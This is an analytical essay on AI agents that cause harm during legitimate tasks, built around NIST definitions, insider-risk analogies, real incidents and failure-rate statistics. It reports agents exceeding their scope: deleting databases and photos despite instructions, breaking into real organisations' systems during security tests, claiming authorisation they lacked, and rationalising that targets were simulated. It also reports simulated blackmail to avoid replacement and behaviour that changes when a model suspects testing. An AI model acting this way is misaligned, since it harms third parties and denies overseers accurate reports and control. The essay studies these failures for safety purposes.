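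*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guide, takes its definition of a cybersecurity incident from FISMA, the law on information security in US federal agencies. The definition covers any occurrence that jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority". Anthropic objects that an agent using permissions it was given arguably has lawful authority, and that the harm often lies in what the agent did rather than in the state of any data. It adds that all seven of the guide's examples involve an attacker.

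The point about the examples is correct. They include ransomware, phishing and flooding a website with traffic, and none is an accident. But the definition is wider than Anthropic's summary. It also counts breaking, or being about to break, the law or an organisation's own rules on security and acceptable use. This part applies even to someone acting with lawful authority. If the company in the salary case had a policy against working out colleagues' pay, the agent's subtraction could have counted as an incident. But the company would have needed to write that policy beforehand, and companies mostly write acceptable use policies for people.

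The email case also fits the definition better than Anthropic acknowledges. Losing 940 wanted messages is plainly a loss of availability. The agent acted without lawful authority if the user authorised only what they meant, but not if they authorised whatever the account could do, and a lawyer could argue either side. Even if the loss was not an incident, it may have been what Nelson and colleagues call an adverse event, which is any event with a negative consequence, regardless of cause. Their guide deals only with adverse events in cybersecurity, but the definition does not require an attacker.

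NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment also covers harm without bad intent, listing accidental, structural and environmental threat sources alongside adversarial ones. Accidental sources are people who make mistakes in their everyday work. Structural ones include software that fails because of ageing, exhausted resources or other conditions beyond its expected operating limits. The agent that deleted the exports fits neither description exactly, because it is not a person and its software did not fail. An assessor could class it as accidental, but the guide would then provide only one scale, for the range of effects. That scale measures how widely the damage would spread and does not help the assessor find where it would start.

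NIST had also noticed the problem before Anthropic wrote. Its January 2026 request for comments lists, among the novel risks of agents, uncompromised models that still threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity. Its examples are models that pursue misaligned objectives or engage in specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. However, a request for comments is not guidance, and this category still depends on harm to information or systems, so it would not cover a refund agent's promise to compensate a customer for lost data, which would leave every system intact.

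Anthropic is right that agents fit awkwardly into NIST's existing categories, but it overstates how consistently those categories assume an attacker or a misuser. The wording matters in practice because a company that files the lost emails under "user error" may never compare them with the lost exports. Anthropic wants shared terms so that developers and companies can compare such failures across systems. It concedes that no definition can settle in advance whether an action was a failure, because that depends on the context and the user's intent.

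Microsoft made the same complaint about incident definitions, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, which summarizes more than 80 comments for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. But the most common position they found was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building new ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, accepts in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that conventional controls can govern an agent's environment and tools, and locates the new risks in the model and the harness.

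NIST's summary of the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), similarly reports wide agreement that agents present novel security threats, that worries about security hold back adoption, and that the fundamentals of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. The comments show what the industry thinks, not how often agents cause harm, and many of the commenters sell agents or products for securing them.

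### Attackers adapt to defences

A security engineer might argue that attacks are harder to foresee because attackers, unlike accidents, respond to defences. NIST's 2012 guide calls this threat shifting. An attacker who meets a new safeguard may wait, choose another target, bring more resources or change methods, and the guide warns that these responses are not always predictable.

Unlike scripted software, an agent may look for another route when a control blocks one, because it still has a task to finish. For example, the agent that sent the calendar message did so because it had no access to email. A new control can therefore become the obstacle in the second stage of an assignment, and may lead the agent to a route the company has thought about less.

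Still, an agent on an ordinary task does not behave like an attacker. Attackers look for the most valuable thing they can reach, learn from failed attempts, hide their tracks and strike on holiday weekends. The agent with the sales report was not looking for the exports, and another folder would have suited it equally well. If a company has left one valuable thing unprotected, a determined attacker will probably find it, while an agent will damage it only if a task happens to involve it.

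A single attack is more dangerous than a single assignment, but agents can perform so many assignments that even a low rate of harm matters. If one task in 10,000 goes badly and a company's agents perform 10,000 tasks a day, the company should expect about one harmful task a day. Defenders can also anticipate attacks by asking what a thief would want. They have no similar way to predict how an agent will respond to a full disk next month, because no one intends the harm that might result.

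### Known classes and unknown instances

Another objection is that most of these failures are already known. Hayum and colleagues acknowledge that many of the security questions agents raise are long-standing, though they think agents also add new challenges. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that cause harm their operators didn't intend, and describes the causes as established failure modes. In one example, a company tells an agent to reduce customer cancellations. The agent discovers that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates until it is harassing people. In another, a badly configured agent checks prices so often that it overwhelms another company's service.

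Even the subscription renewal in the invoice example resembles a case on the public record. Wallsten and Oh Lam mention that Docusign, which sells document-signing software, described to NIST an agent that makes a $1 million renewal without any checkpoint. A company that has read Docusign's filing can no longer call that kind of failure unknown. On this view, the only unknowns are which agent will do it, when, and to whom.

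The objection is largely right, but knowing the class of harm gives the company a control only when someone can write a rule that works for every instance. Overwhelming a service is such a class, because a limit of one request per second prevents it whatever the agent is trying to do. The customer-retention agent is harder to control. A limit of one message per customer per week would prevent a flood of messages, but not a single cruel one. Hardly any such rule exists for misreading an ambiguous request, short of confirming every request or making every action reversible.

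People have long known that "and" can be ambiguous, but the ambiguity persists. In 2024 the US Supreme Court split 6–3 over what the word meant in a list of conditions in a sentencing law. Professionals had drafted that law and Congress had passed it, and users are unlikely to word their instructions to email agents more carefully.

Attacks also come in known classes with unknown instances. A company may expect phishing without knowing who will send the next fake login page. But knowing the class tends to help more with attacks than with legitimate assignments, because different attacks often share a detectable step, such as a login from a strange device. An attacker who steals a valid password can avoid many alarms, but if the security team calls the account's owner, the owner will deny having done anything. The user with the missing emails, by contrast, would have to admit asking for something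 similar.

The term "unknown unknown" is therefore too strong for many agent failures. A company can often predict that an agent will someday misread a request or take a shortcut, but it usually can't predict which request or which shortcut. For some classes of failure, it needs to know that before it can write a rule.

### Companies already manage careless employees

The best of the three objections is probably that employers have always given vague instructions, and companies cope by keeping backups, requiring second signatures, training their staff and buying insurance. A human analyst with a full disk and twenty minutes left might also have deleted the exports. The many commenters who wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks seem to take a similar view.

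These methods rely partly on what employees already know. The analyst may have heard about the dispute at lunch, or may know that Maria in the legal department gets upset when old files disappear. An employee who is unsure can ask a colleague, and often will. A company could write down some of this knowledge for an agent, but it would first have to notice that the knowledge mattered.

Different employees make different mistakes. If a thousand analysts each met a full disk, some would delete old files and others would call the IT department. A thousand copies of one agent may mostly do the same thing, so a mistake can affect the whole company before anyone notices a pattern.

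An agent can be less consistent than a person on close decisions. *RFC AI Agent Security*, a comment to NIST from researchers at Princeton, reports that the same agent, given the same task under identical conditions, frequently produces different outcomes. Its example is an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and refuses it on the other two. A manager who learns that one clerk is too generous can check that clerk's work, but the way such an agent handled the last request is a poor guide to how it will handle the next.

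Agents also have advantages over employees, since they don't get tired and can read the whole policy manual before every task. At a company with good backups and strict approval rules, an agent may differ from a careless employee mostly in how fast and how much it works. Harm from a legitimate assignment would then be hard to foresee with either, though the company has had more practice with people.

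### Where the comparison with insiders fails

To security professionals, an insider is a trusted person who harms an organisation from within. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a January 2025 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, said that hardly anyone was considering how to protect organisations from AI insiders.

Martin and Mercer, who also wrote the RUSI commentary, make the fullest comparison in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025). They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They say insiders differ in whether they intend harm, act under an outsider's direction, or hide what they do, as well as in when they turned harmful and what they can access.

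The agent with the sales report would look innocent on nearly all of these. It intended no harm, took no orders from outsiders, hid nothing and betrayed no one. It was dangerous only because of its access. Much of personnel security consists of looking for grievances, debts and suspicious contacts, which the agent did not have.

Employee vetting can only partly be adapted to AI agents. Before hiring, employers check a person's identity, criminal record and work history. Martin and Mercer accept that none of these checks maps directly onto an AI system, but they suggest substitutes. The developer's documentation could serve as a CV, tests could measure honesty and competence, and a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could keep a register of wrongdoing by AI systems. A company can test an agent far more thoroughly than a job applicant, since it can run thousands of trial tasks overnight.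 But employers vet people largely to detect dishonesty, and an honest agent could have deleted the exports. To reveal that risk, a trial would have had to include a full disk and a folder that looked worthless. The company would also need to repeat the tests whenever it switched to a new version of the model.

Deterrence works on employees because they can lose their jobs or go to prison, but an agent has no salary or freedom to lose. As an equivalent for AI, Martin and Mercer propose deterring outsiders who might plant or manipulate an AI insider, but they offer no way to deter the AI itself. Threats do not stop people from making honest mistakes either, but a clerk who expects to be blamed for a lost file is more likely to ask before deleting it.

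Deterrence could still work on an agent's owner if the injured party can find out who that is. Chocron and colleagues point out that a person who receives harassing messages from an agent can't see which account is behind them, and the company hosting the model has the records but doesn't know about the harm. They propose planting a distinctive string, such as an unusual reference number, in something the agent will read. The hosting company can then search a short period of its logs for that string and find the account. An owner who expects to be found has a reason to supervise the agent more closely. Tracing doesn't help a company whose own agent has deleted the company's files, since the company already knows whose agent it was.

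Loyalty is harder to carry over from employees to AI agents. A loyal analyst cares about the company beyond the task at hand, and so might hesitate to delete old price records. Martin and Mercer speculate that some models might become more trustworthy if their instructions described them as happy employees who love their jobs and are loyal to their employers. But the agent was already serving the manager's request, and more devotion to the deadline might have made the deletion more likely. The agent lacked information about what else the company valued, and loyalty alone would not have supplied it.

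Measures that do not depend on motive, such as limits on access, records of what happened and a second person's approval, carry over best to agents. Some are even easier to apply to agents than to staff. Martin and Mercer describe how staff accumulate access as they change roles because nobody cancels their old permissions. A company can withdraw an agent's permissions after every task without upsetting anyone.

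## Cases in which assigned tasks led agents to cause harm

The agent that deleted the old price records is hypothetical, like most of the examples so far. Since 2025, users and AI companies have described real agents that did damage while working on assigned tasks. The most detailed accounts come from security tests rather than everyday use, because the testers kept full logs.

### Two deletions in everyday use

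In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. By his account on X, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent still deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies from the live database. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he restored it with Replit's rollback feature.

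Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones automatically. Lemkin had stated the scope about as clearly as a user can, but only in his messages to the agent, which still had permission to write to the live data.

In early 2026, the investor Nick Davidov reported another deletion in a post on X. He had asked Cowork, an Anthropic product that adapts its coding agent for office work, to tidy his wife's desktop. The agent asked whether it could delete some temporary files, and he agreed. It then tried to rename a folder but deleted it instead, along with about fifteen years of family photos. He eventually recovered them from Apple's cloud storage. The permission request did not protect the photos because it covered only the temporary files.

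Both accounts come from the users, neither of whom published a complete log. The Replit agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but this is not useful evidence of the cause, since a model can produce that sentence whatever caused the deletion. The two cases show that such losses happen with commercial products, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well.

### Four security exercises that reached real companies

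In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic found the cases by searching its records of past tests. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, a standard test of hacking ability in which the model gets a fictional scenario, a target machine and the job of retrieving a hidden piece of information, the flag. The assignment was legitimate, because companies use such exercises to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

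All four prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag. Presumably nobody saw the need, because in a sealed environment the model can only reach systems in the exercise. With the connection open, the model could reach other systems, and it had no written rule for telling which ones were outside the exercise.

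Claude Mythos 5 was assigned to break into a fictional company. It spent most of its session trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and it succeeded. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. The model then got into the live database of one of those companies. It was still preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

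In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it found a real company with nearly the same name. It downloaded the company's user records, read some of them and deleted an account. In three other runs of the exercise, the agent attacked the same company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the attack ended only when the company's system stopped responding.

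An internal research model lost its target partway through its task when the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While searching for it, the model found unrelated machines and mistook them for other contestants' targets. It got into one organisation's systems and downloaded files. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

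An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 knocked its own target off the network by mistake. It tried to give up because it could no longer do the task, but another configuration error had disabled the command for doing so. It tried to quit seven more times. Meanwhile, it got into an outside organisation's machine, changed some settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model ran out of tokens. Of the four cases, Anthropic has studied this one least. It also finds this case the least worrying, largely because the model tried to quit.

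Three of these models went beyond their targets only after the task had become very hard or impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports something similar about a July 2026 security test in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the 898 test tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198.

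### Why Anthropic revised its account

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covered the first three cases and judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. Anthropic noted that the prompts had told the models they had no internet access, so the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they met were simulations. Anthropic also took some comfort from the research model, the newest of the three, which had stopped without any prompting.

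By September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its main evidence was their written reasoning. It had since tested those claims by resampling, in which researchers cut the record of an incident at a chosen point, edit something the model has read, and let the model continue many times. Another model then grades whether each continuation includes the harmful action. If a model attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it stop.

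Signs that it was on the real internet mostly changed what Mythos 5 wrote. The researchers reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, adding such signs. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. In one rerun, it considered that it might be looking at the real package index "or a very complete simulation" and wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

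When the researchers made a blunter edit, adding a line that said the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. In 22% of those reruns, however, it looked for a simulated way to publish. So its view of the situation affected its actions, but only when the evidence was almost impossible to misread.

The researchers also tried a message from the user saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when this message was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had since worked for one turn (a round of reasoning and action), and in 40% after three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The run had more than 1,800 actions, so three turns were a small part of it. A scope rule at the top of a prompt may carry more weight than a message partway through, but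 these results give little reason to rely on a single early warning.

Opus 4.7 responded to different edits. When researchers interrupted the record to ask, it already identified the company as real 89% of the time. It also claimed to have authorisation in 75% of answers, but when asked who had granted it, it acknowledged every time that it had none. In reruns of the unedited record, it went on to interact with the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a years-old business made almost no difference. A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interactions were read-only. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. For this model, one sentence about scope in the original prompt might have been enough to prevent the interactions.

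Resampling also undid the comfort Anthropic had taken from the research model. When researchers reran it from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. This may be less bad than it sounds. If each stretch of ten actions carried its own independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that the model was still attacking after $n$ stretches would be

$$0.945^n$$

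which falls to a half after about 12 stretches, or 120 actions. But if the chances are not independent, because whatever keeps the model going in one stretch also keeps it going in the next, most runs might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

In another set of reruns, the instructions allowed the same model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, provided it gave a valid reason. It quit every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

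None of these reruns perfectly reproduces the original conditions. The edits may look artificial, and the models start with a record of misconduct that may encourage more of it. Comparisons between reruns are less affected by these problems than any single percentage, because the reruns share most of the same flaws. Anthropic still holds that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. The July post described the isolation failure correctly but presented the models' subsequent behavior too favorably.

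### Biased reasoning and recklessness

In its revised account, Anthropic faults the models for biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing. Recklessness means continuing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm.

A later test suggests that Mythos 5 was biased in how it interpreted evidence during the incident. Anthropic gave separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

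That comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the copies had not been told in a prompt that there was no internet. Anyone who trusts the organisers should discount signs of reality somewhat. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each sign of reality is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent signs would then cancel the prompt, since 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. Mythos 5 saw far more than ten signs, but they were not independent, because a good replica of the internet would produce all of them together. The July post had made the related point that security exercises commonly include realistic details.

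The better evidence is that the model's answers changed with factors unrelated to whether the internet was real. When researchers described a question as a private note that operators would not read, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in about 88% of answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, that figure had fallen to about 15%, even though the model had kept receiving signs that the internet was real.

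In one exchange, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the estimate to between 1% and 2%. In 56% of many such exchanges, it fell back on claiming that everything was certainly simulated, and in 7% it stopped or scaled back. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools for reading its internal activity gave hints of doubts it had not written down, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

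Opus 4.7 acted recklessly even though it knew that the company was real. It attacked anyway because it assumed that anything it could reach from the exercise must be part of it. In reruns, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. The research model, by contrast, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion, but it admitted the bias when asked and backed off once it recognised a real company.

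Mythos 5 had both faults, and a second incident gave outsiders a chance to study them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a similar exercise in which testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. AISI reports that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

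Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much evidence it would take to stop the model. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary because the full history would not fit in its working memory. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the maintainer.

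With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run where it continued the task. Even when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Of the seven models they compared, six frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would hurt real people.

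Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used an assistant would have the same file. Careless reasoning would presumably have produced some errors that favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

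This makes it less reliable to check an agent by asking it whether an action would be acceptable. Even a correct answer may be a poor guide to what the agent will do halfway through a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this because they had no access to the details of the training.

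### Repeating the incidents in simulation

A handful of incidents cannot give a reliable rate, so Anthropic built simulations that shared the incidents' main features. In the capture-the-flag version, an automated auditor creates the model's environment, including a realistic but fake internet, and the only solution lies outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did at least one thing such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

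The simulated prompts stated the scope that the real ones had left out, so missing instructions cannot fully explain the incidents. The exact percentages are less informative because the auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour, and an environment that did not react to the model would probably produce lower rates. Moreover, in every severely harmful run, the model wrote that the situation was fake in some way, which was true in these tests. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people it met as bots or actors.

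Mythos 5 had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. In simulated tests, a model that noticed evidence of the simulation in its surroundings was reasoning well, and attacking a fake company harms nobody. Because a model can be wrong about this, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that it is in a simulation. They add that some models write this even when people are using them for real work.

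*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an earlier simulated test by Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, found nearly the opposite pattern. It tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at fictional companies. Each agent had a harmless goal, such as promoting American competitiveness. In the best-known scenario, the agent learned from company emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the agent that afternoon. The researchers varied whether the company's new direction conflicted with the agent's goal and whether the agent faced replacement.

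Under both pressures, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sent blackmail messages in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. With neither pressure, none of the models did. Explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

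The two sets of results are compatible. An agent that suspects its character is being tested has reason to behave well, while one that believes a hacking exercise is simulated has reason to think that the target is part of the exercise and that attacking it is allowed. Järviniemi and colleagues noticed both effects. They suspect that one later model, Opus 5.5, attacked less partly because it more often wrote that someone might be testing its alignment, and they left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognised simulations too readily. A model that recognises a test can therefore look better or worse than it is.

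*Agentic Misalignment* is less directly relevant to ordinary assignments than the 2026 incidents are. Its scenarios threatened the agent with replacement, put a secret where the agent would find it and left it few other options. The paper reported no known cases of such behaviour in real use. An agent sending out a sales report may have to deal with a full disk, but not a threat of replacement. Anthropic also found no goal beyond the assigned task in the four Claude incidents.

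### From security tests to everyday work

Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. This view has considerable merit. In a hacking exercise, breaking into a system is the assigned work, so a mistake about which system belongs to the exercise is enough to cause serious harm. An agent that processes invoices would have to make that mistake and also decide that its task required a break-in.

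The tests also ran without the protections that come with commercial products, because they were meant to find out what the models could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have added a layer of defence. After its own incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of security test. It found that this tendency can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model).

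A hundredfold drop would turn a rate of 30% into 0.3%, which would still add up over thousands of tasks of that difficulty, though few companies have so many impossible ones. OpenAI says only that such a drop "can" happen, not that every model or task shows it. A company that builds its own agent on an OpenAI model also writes its own harness and system prompt, which may work less well than ChatGPT's.

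Anthropic ran another simulation with more ordinary tasks, in software engineering, data engineering and systems administration rather than hacking. The model could not finish these tasks without testing or crossing the limits of its environment. Mythos 5 attempted to cross them in 59% of runs, an older model, Sonnet 4.6, in 70%, and Opus 5 in 15%. Mythos 5.1 never did. Agents can therefore be reckless outside hacking exercises too, but models differ so much that a company can learn little about its own agent from results for another.

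Commercial safeguards did not prevent the two deletions in everyday use, either. Lemkin and Davidov were using finished products on ordinary tasks, and each agent deleted things its user had not agreed to lose. The damage was smaller than in the security tests, and both users could undo it. In these cases, as in the tests, an agent used access it still had to act beyond its scope, and an instruction or a limited approval was not enough to stop it.

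The most important unknown in estimating the risk in everyday work is how often agents meet the conditions that trigger these failures. Anthropic says it does not know how often impossible tasks or unclear authorisation come up in deployment. A company could start to find out by counting how many of its agents' tasks are blocked by problems such as a missing file, a locked account or a full disk.

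## Estimating failures that testing has not shown

Suppose a company tests its agent on 10,000 tasks before release and it causes no harm. The company can't tell whether the agent is harmless or causes harm too rarely to show up in the test. But if the test tasks resemble the real ones, the company can work out how high the rate of harm could still be.

### What a clean record allows

Let $p$ be the chance that one task causes harm. If the tasks are independent, the chance that $n$ tasks in a row go well is $(1-p)^n$. A high $p$ would make a clean record very unlikely. By convention, statisticians discard every value of $p$ that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies

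$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. Drug researchers use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which matters for very small trials. After ten patients without a side effect, the exact limit is 26%, while the rule of three gives 30%.

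After 10,000 tasks without a failure, the upper limit on the company's failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If its agents handle a million tasks a day, that limit is equivalent to 300 harmful tasks a day, though the true number may be zero. To lower the limit to one a day, the company would need three million tasks without a failure, and a single failure during that testing would raise the limit again.

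A company that runs the same task many times learns a lot about that task but little about others. If the 10,000 runs were 100 different tasks repeated 100 times each, then $n$ is closer to 100 for estimating what share of tasks are dangerous, and the limit is about 3%.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

Most companies will have some failures on record and will want to know whether they have seen the main kinds. Suppose a company has logged 40 failures and sorted them by kind. Twelve are each the only one of their kind, and the other 28 belong to kinds that occurred at least twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

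$$\frac{12}{40} = 30\%$$

The reason becomes clear if one failure in the log is treated as the latest. It would look new if no other failure in the log were of the same kind, which is true of 12 of the 40. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the method to a 1953 paper by Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking in Britain.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews mathematical guarantees for the estimate. If the failures are independent samples, the likely error shrinks with the square root of their number, so collecting four times as many would halve it. With only forty failures, the true figure here could easily be 15% or 45%. The estimate also depends on how the company sorts its failures. If it counts all wrong deletions as one kind of failure, fewer kinds will occur only once, and the estimate will fall even though the agent is no safer.

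Dividing by the number of tasks instead of the number of failures may be more useful. If the 40 failures came from 10,000 tasks, about 12 in 10,000 future tasks should fail in a way the company has not seen before. At a million tasks a day, that is 1,200 such failures daily.

Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies the same estimate to fuzzing. In its main example, a fuzzer ran on an image library for 12 hours and generated 63.6 million inputs without a crash. Of the paths that these inputs took through the code, 447 had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. Any new kind of crash would also be a new path, so the same figure is an upper limit on the chance of finding one. After 24 hours, the limit had fallen below one in a million.

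Böhme points out that this limit covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate. Related forecasts can also be wrong when the fuzzer changes how it picks inputs. Ten minutes into one run, the method predicted that the tests would cover 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15, but they covered 83.3%.

### When real tasks differ from the tests

The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that future tasks come from the same mix as the tested ones. Suppose a share $s$ of real tasks involves a situation that the tests left out, such as a full disk, and the agent does harm in a fraction $q$ of those tasks. Its overall rate of harm is then

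$$p_{\text{real}} = (1-s)\,p_{\text{tested}} + s\,q$$

More testing lowers the limit on $p_{\text{tested}}$ but doesn't help estimate $q$. If 1% of a million daily tasks involve a situation missing from the tests and the agent does harm in 5% of those, it will do harm 500 times a day, even if it passed a billion tests. The Good–Turing estimate has the same weakness. If no test includes a full disk, the failures it causes can't appear in the log even once, so they don't raise the estimate.

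Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most pre-release tests cover too little, are unrepresentative and are easy to recognise as tests. OpenAI has tried to fix this by taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's reply and having the new model write another (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI, 2026). GPT-5.2 classified almost all standard tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations, about the same share as for real conversations.

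After release, OpenAI compared its predictions with what the models did, across 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for something that happens 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical prediction would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were much larger. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, but at a million messages a day, such behaviour could still occur up to about five times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

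Replaying an agent's work is harder, because a replayed agent could delete real files. OpenAI had another model imitate the agent's tools, using records of 120,000 tasks that its employees had given coding agents. When the imitating model could consult the original code and past tool responses, a model trying to tell real runs from simulated ones did no better than chance. But old records can't include tasks that users will think of only once a more capable agent is available.

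Another approach is to extrapolate from small tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, instead of just recording whether it did. It then uses the pattern among the riskiest questions to predict how risky the worst question will be in a set up to 1,000 times as large. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) made similar forecasts for unseen questions, but the unseen questions came from the same pool of 309 questions and their paraphrases. Neither paper studied changes in the kind of question. The 2025 paper recommends small beta tests as one way to get representative questions.

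### Anthropic's search for incidents

Counting failures can be difficult even after they have happened. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, 2026, and two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Among 141,006 runs, it found six in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

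Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but that rate would be misleading for other kinds of work because all the runs were cybersecurity tests. Four of the six attacked the same company in the same exercise, so they were hardly independent.

The count was also incomplete. The search, which Anthropic ran using AI agents, missed a set of records from tests with internet access. Staff found these records in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and the records contained a fourth incident. If each exercise counts as one kind, two of the first six runs were the only ones of their kind, and Good–Turing gives a one-in-three chance that the next would be of a new kind. It was, but six runs are far too few to make the estimate reliable.

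Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, many of them from work unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million records that remained. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

The rule of three does not reliably show here that further incidents occur in fewer than one in 160 million records. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that finding zero events does not prove a treatment harmless. It recommends asking how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Only about 2% of Anthropic's 481 million records went on to the second stage, so most of them probably gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone outside.

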